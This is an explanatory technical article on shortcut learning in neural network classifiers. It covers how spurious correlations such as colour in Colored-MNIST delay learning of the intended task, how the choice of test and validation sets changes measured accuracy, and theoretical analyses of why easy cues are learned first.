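# Shortcut learning: how spurious correlations in training data affect the speed of learning the intended task

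## What a shortcut is and what it means to learn a task quickly

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using an easy cue that usually accompanies the right answer, and makes little or no use of the property that defines the task. A standard example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them, which does well on cows in fields but fails on a cow on a beach. Such a cue also delays learning of the intended task, and the length of the delay depends on how often the cue agrees with the right answer in the training data.

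In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) built a dataset with a measurable shortcut by colouring MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 greyscale training images. They drew ten colours at random and assigned one to each digit. In one version, they gave 95% of the images of each digit that digit's colour, with a little random variation, and the other 5% one of the nine remaining colours. Of roughly 6,000 sevens, about 5,700 therefore have the sevens' colour and 300 do not. The task is to name the digit, but a rule that reads only colour would score 95% on the training images.

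Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers on this dataset, Colored-MNIST, and tested it on images where each digit appears equally often in every colour. It classified 77.63% of them correctly. The same kind of network reached 96.41% when trained on images with no link between digit and colour.

Digit shape is the *core feature* here, the property of the input that defines the intended task and predicts the label everywhere. Colour has a *spurious correlation* with the label, an association that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. In an *aligned* example, the cue points to the correct label (a seven in the sevens' colour), while in a *conflicting* example it points to a wrong one (a seven in the threes' colour). The *aligned share*, p, is the fraction of training examples that are aligned, so p = 0.95. The same fraction in a test set is q,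 which is 0.1 in the balanced test above because only one of the ten colours is the digit's own.

Almost all of the network's errors were on conflicting test images, where it scored 75.17%. If it classified practically every aligned image correctly, its balanced score should be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 75.17 = 77.65%, which is almost exactly the measured figure.

The value of p that means "no correlation" depends on the number of classes. It is 0.5 in a balanced two-class task and 0.1 with ten classes and ten colours. In both cases, p = 1 is a perfect correlation.

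### When a correlation becomes a shortcut

A spurious correlation in the data does no harm unless a model relies on it. Nam and colleagues trained a network to name digits whose colour was correlated with their identity at p = 0.99, and its accuracy fell to 50.34% on the balanced test. They then made colour the target and digit shape the spurious cue, with an equally strong correlation. That network scored 99.97%, against 100% for one trained without any correlation. Colour was easier to learn, so the network did not rely on digit shape.

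A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated cue that the model comes to rely on, though definitions differ slightly. *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, by Murali, Puli and colleagues, counts only spurious features that are easier than the core feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) counts any spurious correlation on which a model bases its decision. The broader definition is safer, since the survey also describes models that relied on a spurious cue that was not inherently easier. Still, shortcuts are usually easy cues, and gradient training tends to pick up easy cues first, a tendency called *simplicity bias*.

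One can test whether a model relies on a cue by changing the cue, keeping the right answer fixed, and seeing whether performance drops. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, did this on a task that doesn't involve images, using a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values without reordering them cannot change which one does better. But the stretching changed the model's inputs, and R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to inputs that the stretching doesn't affect scored 0.45 both times, which was worse than the first model on the ordinary test but better on the more important test with stretched values.

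Which correlations count as spurious depends on the task. The survey's example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird, but if the task is to classify the habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird is the spurious cue. The images alone don't determine which task the designer intended.

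The general idea goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had described under separate names, such as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. In one case, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate. In a toy example, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer correlated with shape. The paper defined shortcuts by the behaviour of the finished model, as rules that work on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. Later work focused on the speed of learning.

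### Aligned share, coverage and ease of learning

Treating p as "the strength of the shortcut" conflates three things that can vary separately.

Every Colored-MNIST image has a colour, so the cue is always present. Many real cues are not. Take a watermark that appears on 5% of the images, all of them in one class. *Cue coverage*, the fraction of examples that contain the cue at all, is 0.05, yet the watermark is right every time it appears. In general

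p = coverage × (share of cue-bearing examples in which the cue is right)

which gives p = 0.05 for the watermark and makes a perfectly predictive cue look feeble. The conflicting share equals 1 − p only when coverage is complete. For the watermark it is zero.

Neural networks can learn a shortcut even at very low coverage. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), who call coverage "spurious frequency", added a fixed pattern to a handful of training images from a single class. They then measured the fraction of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was random noise over the whole image, that fraction rose markedly between zero and three altered training images on all three datasets. Three images out of 60,000 is a coverage of 0.005%. Accuracy dropped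 significantly on test images with the pattern added but hardly changed on ordinary ones, so a standard evaluation would have missed the shortcut.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built inputs from two hidden features and varied both properties independently. In one setting, the core feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times larger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The same happened with images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a common image network, was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

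So we can infer little about learning speed from p = 0.95 alone. To measure the effect of p, we have to hold the cue and its coverage fixed and change only how often the cue agrees with the label.

### How training works, as far as the formulas need it

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when predictions are bad. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the network turns an input x into one raw score, the *logit* h(x). The *sigmoid* function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts scores into probabilities, so the model gives the correct label a probability of σ(y·h(x)). The *cross-entropy loss* on that example is

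loss = −log σ(y·h(x))

A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A logit of 2.94 means a probability of 0.95 for the label +1, so the loss is 0.05 if the label is +1 and 3.0 if it is −1. With ten classes, the network produces ten logits, and a similar function turns them into ten probabilities.

The value 2.94 is the best that a model can do from the cue alone when p = 0.95. Suppose a two-class model sees only the cue and gives a score m to whichever label the cue points to. Its average loss is −p·log σ(m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−m), which is smallest where σ(m) = p, that is, at

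m = log(p / (1 − p))

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive this cue-only logit in *Complexity Matters* as a step in their analysis of the delay. The logit is 4.60 at p = 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to every weight and moving each weight a little way downhill. Computing the slope over the whole dataset is expensive, so in practice each step uses a small random sample, a *mini-batch*. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, write the step in its usual form:

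new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the loss over the b examples in the batch)

Here η is the *learning rate*, b is the batch size, and an *epoch* is one pass through the training set. With b = 100, an epoch of Colored-MNIST takes 600 steps, and a batch contains about five conflicting images at p = 0.95 and about one at p = 0.99. *Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation, applies this procedure to the average loss with no correction for shortcuts.

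Learning speed depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the logit. This slope has size 1 − σ(y·h(x)), which is one minus the probability that the model already gives to the correct label. It scales each example's contribution to the weight gradient. The factor is 0.05 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 when the model is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of 0.05.

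### Clashing notation

Papers on this subject use λ for opposite quantities. Qiu and colleagues use it for the aligned share, while *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), which studies a closely related problem, uses it for the conflicting share. Both papers plot training runs at p = 0.9, which the first labels λ = 0.9 and the second labels λ = 0.1.

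The name Colored-MNIST also refers to more than one dataset. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses it for a two-class dataset of red and green digits, 0–4 against 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Because of the flipped labels, a model that recognises every digit gets only 75% accuracy, while a model that uses only colour gets 80% in one training set and 90% in the other. In the version by Nam and colleagues, the digit always predicts the label correctly, so a model that uses colour is less accurate than it could be.

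| Work | Symbol | What it counts | Conversion | One setting, as p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | p_align | aligned share | p = p_align | 0.95 |
| Qiu and colleagues | λ | aligned share | p = λ | λ = 0.9 gives 0.9 |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | λ | conflicting share | p = 1 − λ | λ = 0.1 gives 0.9 |
| Barsbey and colleagues | ρ | conflicting share | p = 1 − ρ | ρ = 0.025 gives 0.975 |
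| Hermann and colleagues | ρ_s | aligned share | p = ρ_s | 0.85 |
| *Invariant Risk Minimization* | p^e | conflicting share | p = 1 − p^e | p^e = 0.2 gives 0.8 |

### Slower learning and no learning

*Convergence time* is the number of training steps or epochs a model needs to reach a stated accuracy on the intended task. That accuracy has to be measured on a test where the cue doesn't help. On data that resemble the training set, a network would pass a 95% threshold by using colour alone, and convergence would be recorded before it had learned anything about digits.

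Qiu and colleagues count the epochs until the correlation between the model's predictions and the core feature reaches 0.95 on balanced inputs. For two balanced classes this correlation is 2 × accuracy − 1, so their threshold is 97.5% accuracy. They compare this count with the number of epochs the same network needs at p = 0.5 (for ten-colour Colored-MNIST the baseline would be p = 0.1). The ratio of the two directly measures the delay. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, since the network that ended at 77.63% accuracy had passed a 75% threshold but never reached 90%, and so has no convergence time for the higher threshold.

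Whether a network has "learned" the intended task depends on the measure, because it can represent digit shape internally while its output still follows colour. *Decoded accuracy* is the network's accuracy after refitting only the last layer on balanced data. It can therefore cross a threshold well before the accuracy of the model's own predictions does.

A long delay can look just like a failure to learn. Qiu and colleagues found that even at p = 0.99 their networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) similarly found that colour rose quickly on a two-class Colored-MNIST, and digit category became dominant only later. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after enough steps to have learned the core feature without the cue, their network classifies nearly all aligned examples correctly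 and nearly all conflicting ones wrongly. This doesn't show that the failure is permanent, because the theorem covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the conflicting share shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger. For a constant conflicting share, they give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature.

These results come mostly from settings with an endless supply of fresh examples. Real training sets are finite, which can make a delay permanent. Colored-MNIST at p = 0.95 has only about 3,000 conflicting images, and a large network can memorise them one by one. Once it has, the factor 1 − σ(y·h(x)) is close to zero for every training image, so further training does little to move the network towards using digit shape. Qiu and colleagues found that slower convergence went with worse final performance when they limited the amount of data. A training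 run that ends below the threshold therefore gives only a lower bound on convergence time, and we cannot tell from the final accuracy whether more steps would have helped.

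## Choosing test sets that show which feature has been learned

How quickly a network appears to learn the intended task depends on q, the share of aligned examples in the test set. If every example contains the cue, each one is either aligned or conflicting, so

accuracy = q × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on conflicting examples)

Consider two models for a two-class task with p = 0.95. One uses only colour, so it gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong. The other, which we call the 99/60 model, has partly learned shape and scores 99% on aligned examples and 60% on conflicting ones.

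| Test set | Colour-only model | 99/60 model |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95, same as training | 95% | 97.05% |
| q = 0.5, balanced | 50% | 79.5% |
| q = 0.05, reversed | 5% | 61.95% |

When q matches training, the two models' accuracies are only about two points apart, and the colour-only model seems to have mastered the task. Raising the convergence threshold above 95% only partly fixes this. To reach the 97.5% threshold that Qiu and colleagues use, a model must get at least 95% of conflicting examples right on a balanced test, but on a test with q = 0.95 it can get half of them wrong.

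In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) tracked a ResNet-18 through its first 1,000 training steps on images with a cue that was reversed at test time. Early in the run, accuracy was 95% on data like the training set and 20% on the reversed test set. Accuracy on the data like the training set had levelled off after about 200 steps, while accuracy on the reversed set recovered slightly but stayed below 50%. With 16 images per step, anyone who measured only the first accuracy would have concluded that the network had learned the task after about 3,200 images.

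The formula is linear in q, so scores at two values of q determine the score at any other. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a two-class example in which colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. At p = 0.98, accuracy was close to 99% on the training data and 14% on the reversed test. If we treat the training score as a score on fresh data, the formula gives accuracies of roughly 100% on aligned examples and 12% on conflicting ones. Accuracy on a balanced test would then have been about 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

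### What each kind of test set shows

A random held-out split has the same correlation as the training data, so it measures how well the model will do if that correlation holds. As a shortcut gets stronger, the score on this split can rise even while the model gets worse at the intended task. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2% on a test with the same kind of bias. On an unbiased test, the mean average precision for trucks (a standard detection score) fell by 21%.

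A matched test also contains few conflicting examples, which are the ones that show which feature the model has learned. With 1,000 test examples at q = 0.95, only 50 are conflicting, and the standard error on a conflicting accuracy of 60% is about 7 percentage points. Having 500 conflicting examples would reduce it to about 2 points.

On a balanced test set, a model that uses only the cue scores at chance. The set is therefore well suited to measuring convergence on the intended task, but poorly suited to showing when the model learns the shortcut. An untrained two-class model guesses, so it scores about 50% on both aligned and conflicting examples. Once it has learned only the cue, such as colour, it scores 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, which also averages to 50%. The balanced accuracy curve can thus stay flat while the network goes from guessing to relying entirely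 on the shortcut.

A reversed test separates these two states, because a model that has learned nothing stays at chance while a model that follows the shortcut falls far below it. Hu and colleagues trained five networks on coloured digits and reversed the link between colour and digit at test time. Average accuracy fell from 97.64% to 0.28%, far below chance, which shows that the networks were following colour. But a reversed test is a bad way to choose between models. A model that ignores colour and recognises shape 70% of the time would beat the 99/60 model by eight points at q = 0.05, though it would be nine and a half points worse on a balanced test.

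Another option is to remove the cue, for instance by showing the digits in grey, to test whether the model can do the task from the core feature alone. But removing a cue also makes the input unfamiliar, and networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs without having learned any shortcut. Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 digits that were all red, so that colour carried no information about the digit. It scored 98.9% on red digits but only 27.1% on yellow, 11.6% on green and 9.1% on blue. A drop in score when the cue is removed is therefore weak evidence of shortcut learning on its own. The evidence is stronger if a network trained without the correlation does well on the same test.

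Test sets of natural photographs are less artificial. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found spurious cues in 357 of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and ranked the images in those classes by how strongly the cues appeared. For example, they ranked otters in water above otters on land. All 89 models they tested did worse on images with weak cues. In some classes, though, models did worse when the cue was present, because that cue was even more strongly correlated with another class. Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd viewpoint, so the performance gap is only an approximate measure of reliance on the cue.

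Finally, a test set can keep the cue and remove the core feature, for example by showing a coloured blob with no digit. A model that still predicts the label associated with the cue has learned the cue. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies this idea to reward models that judge responses using both text and images, removing the image so that any success has to come from the text. For photographs, one can cut the image into patches and shuffle them, which disrupts an object's shape but keeps its texture. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses shuffling to find predictions that don't depend on an object's structure. Tests like these can show when a network learns the cue, but not whether it has learned the core feature, because a network that has learned both will also pass.

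### Worst-group and decoded accuracy

The accuracy on conflicting examples is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on one class. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) follows the usual convention of defining a group as one combination of label and cue. Two digit classes and two colours make four groups, of which two are conflicting. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. The 99/60 model might get 85% of the conflicting examples right in one class and 35% in the other. Its balanced accuracy would still be 79.5%, but its worst-group accuracy would be at most 35%.

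Low worst-group accuracy isn't enough to determine why a model fails, since a model that always gives the same answer also scores zero. The measure is also noisy when there are many groups. Ten digits in ten colours make 100 groups, so a balanced test set of 10,000 images has 100 images in each. If the true accuracy were 75% in every group, the lowest of the 100 measured accuracies would typically be around 64%.

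All of these tests measure what the model's output depends on. Decoded accuracy measures what the earlier layers represent, and the two can differ a lot. Wang and colleagues refitted only the classification layer of existing networks on images with weak cues, and the gap between images with strong and weak cues closed at little cost in ordinary accuracy. So the networks already represented much of what they needed, and their last layers had been weighting it badly. (This also makes refitting a remedy.)

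The opposite mistake is to assume that a network uses everything that can be decoded from it. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) fitted a linear classifier to the internal representations of a network pretrained on chest X-rays. It predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.973 and pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, with an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Sex was easier to decode than the disease, which makes it a plausible shortcut, but this alone doesn't show that a diagnosis based on these representations relies on it.

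Using decoded accuracy to time learning requires a baseline from the untrained network. Even before training, the network passes on some information about digit shape, so decoded accuracy starts above chance, and only the rise from that starting value reflects learning.

### Changing the test by degrees

Hu and colleagues also tested intermediate shifts, using six levels of correlation shift for each dataset. One dataset contained digits in four colours. The other contained celebrity photographs from CelebA, with gender as the label and hair colour as the cue. Accuracy barely changed over the first levels and then fell sharply. On the faces, average accuracy was 99.13% on data like the training set and 28.34% at the largest shift.

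A fixed model's accuracy is linear in q, so that curve bends either because the six levels were unevenly spaced or because the models changed from level to level. A plot of accuracy against "degree of shift" is hard to interpret unless it gives both p and q.

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) presents a series of tests for few-shot audio classification, where a model gets only one or five labelled recordings of each new class. Each recording mixes a target sound, such as coughing, with an unrelated background, such as a vacuum cleaner, and 16,378 mixtures remained after manual checks. In the matched condition, the labelled and test recordings of a class share the same backgrounds. In the mismatched condition, the backgrounds change and may also occur with other classes.

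With five labelled recordings per class, every method was less accurate in the mismatched condition than in the matched one. The accuracy of one standard method, which assigns each recording to the class with the nearest average, fell from 95.30% to 86.98% when it used CLAP, a large pretrained audio network. Across eleven methods using CLAP, matched accuracy ranged from 94.83% to 97.43%, but the drop ranged from 1.75 to 13.65 percentage points, so matched accuracy was almost no help in predicting which methods would drop the most. With one labelled recording per class and a small network, the drops were mostly smaller, and a few methods had no drop.

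Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested recordings without any background. Accuracy was lower than with matched backgrounds but higher than with mismatched ones. Removing the noise should have made the target sounds easier to recognise, so the models' higher accuracy with the familiar noise is good evidence that they were using it. In a harder version, every background that accompanied one class in the labelled recordings also appeared in the test recordings of all the other classes, and the drops in accuracy were larger for all methods. The gap between matched and mismatched results also grew as the background got louder, but loudness affects how easily a model can pick up the cue and does not change q.

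### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy without the cue?

On many benchmarks with shifted test data, models that do better on ordinary test data also do better on the shifted data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and some have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions under which a shifted test can measure reliance on a spurious correlation, and show that under these conditions, models' accuracy on the shifted test should not have a strong positive relationship with their accuracy on the training distribution. Most of the leading benchmarks do show such a relationship. On this view, their test data differ from the training data, but without a harmful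 change in the spurious correlation.

The accuracy formula shows how this can happen. Compare the 99/60 model with one that scores 96% on aligned and 85% on conflicting examples. The 99/60 model has higher accuracy when q is above about 0.89, and the 96/85 model does when q is below that. Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.9 therefore weakens the correlation without changing which model ranks higher. However, better models may improve on both aligned and conflicting examples, in which case the line would appear even on a test of conflicting examples alone. A positive relationship is therefore a reason to inspect a benchmark more closely, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is useless.

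In a second 2025 paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not seen, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the full test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. In a wildlife dataset, the correlation fell from 0.89 over the full test set to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images from a new camera. The images left out of this subset looked like the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

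The researchers selected the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another, because anyone who searches through enough examples can find a subset with a negative correlation. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the two sets of models came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. The method doesn't identify which cue is responsible, and the size of the effect varied. In a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, only a subset of about 6–8% showed a clear negative correlation.

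The reversed CelebA test by Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though it covers only six networks. DenseNet-121 had the highest matched accuracy, 99.80%, but the second-lowest reversed accuracy, 24.15%. VGG11 had the lowest matched accuracy, 98.70%, but the second-highest reversed accuracy, 33.70%. Ordinary accuracy seems to predict accuracy under a shift reasonably well when the shift leaves the correlation mostly intact, but not reliably when the shift breaks it.

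### The validation set changes the winner

Tuning adds another choice of q, because researchers pick the learning rate, the stopping time and often the training method by comparing scores on a validation set. The 99/60 model scores higher than the 96/85 model on a validation set with q = 0.95 (97.05% to 95.45%), but lower on a balanced one (79.5% to 90.5%).

Early stopping has a similar effect on measured learning speed. The usual rule ends training when validation performance stops improving. In the ResNet-18 run described above, matched accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, while reversed accuracy was starting to recover. Early stopping on a matched validation set could have ended that run before the network made real progress on the intended task, and a delay in learning the task would have looked like a permanent failure to learn it.

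In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and found that no method was best across all datasets and kinds of shift. In their experiments on spurious correlation, they chose settings using validation data that resembled the training set, then tested on data where all combinations of label and spurious feature were equally common. This protocol is realistic for someone with no balanced validation data, but it can penalise a method if the settings that work best on the balanced test give mediocre results on the validation data.

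Sun and colleagues tested standard training and group DRO, a method that optimises for the worst-performing group, on a dataset of toxic comments where the cue was whether a comment related to a minority group. Standard training had higher average accuracy (88.00% against 84.46%), but group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy (79.66% against 68.16%). They tuned each method separately for each measure, so no single trained model necessarily achieved both of the accuracies reported for its method.

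Balancing the validation set only helps if it contains enough conflicting examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups had only two validation examples each in all datasets but one. Validation scores substantially overestimated test performance, and the wrong settings sometimes scored highest. With only two examples, a high score can easily be due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 30% on a group gets both examples right 9% of the time. If someone tries 20 settings that each produce a model with this accuracy, and the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one model gets both right.

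### When the correlation will persist

Relying on the cue can reduce errors if the correlation will hold wherever the model is used. In the two-class example with p = 0.98, a predictor that used only shape scored about 85% on every test. By the estimates above, the model that relied on colour would do better whenever q is above about 0.83.

Sun and colleagues make a more general case for using cues. Suppose an X-ray is ambiguous and the disease is much more common in one group of patients than in another. Knowing the patient's group then improves the diagnosis, as long as the model has the right prevalence for the hospital where it is used. Sun and colleagues trained models at p = 0.95 and tested them at 21 values of q from 0 to 1, first on two-class coloured digits and then on chest X-rays with sex as the cue. The standard model got steadily worse as q moved away from its training value.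 Models designed to ignore the cue performed about equally well at every value of q.

Their own method estimates the new correlation from unlabelled test images (as few as 64 in the digit experiment) and adjusts its predictions accordingly. Its curve was U-shaped, matching the models that ignore the cue at q = 0.5, where the cue carries no information, and beating them at lower and higher values, because a reliably reversed cue is as useful as a reliably aligned one. The method needs cue labels during training. It also assumes that images with a given label and cue look the same in the training and test data, which would not hold at a new hospital with a different scanner.

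For a decision about deployment, q should match the value expected in use, preferably with a range around it if the correlation might drift. Average error may not be the only concern, because at q = 0.95 the 99/60 model is right 97% of the time but wrong for 40% of the people or cases that don't fit the pattern. Measuring learning speed still requires a test on which the cue doesn't help, whatever the deployment data look like.

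### Which curves to log

The most useful record is a pair of curves, aligned accuracy and conflicting accuracy, both on held-out data. Anyone can later combine them into the score for any q, whereas a single overall accuracy can't be taken apart again. A few additions help to explain what the pair shows:

- accuracy for each combination of label and cue, if there are enough examples, which gives worst-group accuracy
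- accuracy on the conflicting *training* examples, since a rise there without a rise on held-out ones suggests memorisation
- decoded accuracy at a handful of checkpoints, starting before the first training step
- with more than two classes, the share of conflicting examples on which the model gives the cue's answer, which separates following the cue from ordinary mistakes

Measurements should be frequent during the first few hundred steps, because the model can learn the shortcut well within one epoch. They can be less frequent after that. If the cue is artificial, recolouring the test images supplies as many conflicting examples as needed. Otherwise the conflicting examples have to come from the training data, and it is best to hold out aligned examples in the same proportion so that p doesn't change. In Colored-MNIST at p = 0.95, holding out 10,000 of the 60,000 images yields about 500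 conflicting images for testing and leaves about 2,500 conflicting images for training.

The network has learned the cue at roughly the time its accuracy on aligned images crosses a threshold. Once its accuracy on conflicting images crosses the same threshold, it can do the intended task even when the cue points to the wrong answer. The baseline run without the correlation needs the same test images and threshold.

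## Why the shortcut is usually learned first

When a cue correlates strongly with the label, accuracy on aligned examples usually rises well before accuracy on conflicting ones. This is usually because networks can extract the cue more easily than the core feature. The aligned share can't explain the order by itself, since the core feature agrees with every label and the cue with only some, so networks would learn the core feature first if only agreement mattered. Three theoretical analyses work out how ease of extraction trades off against p.

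### How one example changes the score of another

Two of the analyses use the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much training on one example changes the network's output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇h(x) · ∇h(x′)

Here ∇h(x) lists how the logit for x changes with each weight. If K(x, x′) is large and positive, a training step that raises the logit for x′ also raises the logit for x. If it is zero, the step leaves the logit for x unchanged.

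In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinite width it keeps its starting value, which makes the course of training much easier to calculate. With cross-entropy loss and very small steps,

rate of change of h(x) = average over training examples of K(x, xᵢ) × yᵢ × (1 − σ(yᵢ·h(xᵢ)))

The last factor is the slope of the loss. At the start, when the logits are 0, it is ½ for every example.

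### Strength times share

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use this equation to compare the starting speeds of the two features, as groundwork for a method of selecting training data. They assume an infinitely wide network whose logit is zero on average before training. The network is the sum of two parts with separate weights, one receiving only the core feature and the other only the cue. Every example carries the core feature with the same strength β_c and the cue with the same strength β_s. If a is the label that the cue points to (+1 or −1), the kernel is

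K(x, x′) = β_c·y·y′ + β_s·a·a′

In the core part, every training example pushes the score towards the correct label, and the score grows at a rate of β_c/2. In the cue part, aligned and conflicting examples push in opposite directions. The net push is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which gives a rate of β_s(2p − 1)/2. The shortcut therefore starts faster when

β_s × (2p − 1) > β_c

On a conflicting example, the two parts push the score in opposite directions. If the condition holds, the score moves towards the wrong label and the expected loss rises above its starting value of 0.69, while the loss on aligned examples falls. The theorem guarantees this for an initial period of unspecified length.

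| p | 2p − 1 | β_s/β_c above which the shortcut starts faster | Starting rate of the correct label's score on conflicting examples, if β_c = 1 and β_s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no ratio is enough | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | +0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | +0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.11 | −0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.02 | −0.24 |

A cue 1.5 times as strong as the core feature is learned first once p, the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, exceeds 0.83. Above p = 0.9, the required strength ratio changes little. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four fifths of the conflicting examples but lowers the ratio only from 1.11 to 1.02. Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,555 aligned and 240 conflicting training images, so p = 0.95 and the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than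 the bird to be learned first.

Fazla and Hashemi also allow strengths to vary between examples. The model's prediction can then improve from the first step on a conflicting image with a clear bird and a faint background, while its predictions on other conflicting images get worse. When there are several cues, their products of strength and (2p − 1) add up. Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and two cues each have strength 0.7 and p = 0.95. Each cue contributes 0.63, which is too little to outweigh the core feature alone. Together they contribute 1.26, so on an image where both cues conflict with the label, the prediction starts moving towards the wrong answer.

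The paper's check of the condition supports the trade-off between strength and share, but not the exact position of the boundary. The paper trains a linear model on two inputs, β_c·y and β_s·a, and reports that the highest loss on conflicting examples behaves differently on either side of β_s(2p − 1) = β_c. But β_c and β_s are the sizes of the inputs in this model, and the kernel depends on their squares. At p = 0.75, the theorem therefore puts the boundary at β_s/β_c ≈ 1.41, while the reported condition puts it at 2.

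### A threshold for parity functions

The condition takes strength as given. Qiu and colleagues derive something similar from the complexity of the two features, using parity functions. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and a parity function multiplies k of them together. Knowing any k − 1 of these values doesn't help predict the product, so the function gets much harder to learn as k grows. The core feature is a parity of c values, and the cue is a parity of s other values, where s is smaller than c.

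For a two-layer network whose output starts at zero, they compare the gradient on the weights of relevant inputs with the gradient on the weights of irrelevant ones. For one favourable set of neurons the differences have sizes

- cue: (p − ½) × |ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁|
- core: ½ × |ξ_c₋₁ − ξ_c₊₁|

The numbers ξₖ are Fourier coefficients of the majority function. Each measures how strongly a majority vote over all n inputs correlates with the parity of k of them. They appear because a neuron with equal weights switches on when most of its inputs are +1. Their size falls roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so each extra input in a parity makes the starting signal weaker.

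If we write G_s and G_c for the two differences in ξ, the cue has the larger starting gradient only when

p > ½ × (1 + G_c/G_s)

This is equivalent to G_s(2p − 1) > G_c, which has the form of the strength-times-share condition with G as the strength. The standard formula for the majority coefficients gives the threshold values of p. With 21 inputs and a core feature that is the parity of ten of them, a cue made of four inputs leads above p = 0.52, a cue of six above 0.62 and a cue of eight above 0.82. A cue as complex as the core feature never leads.

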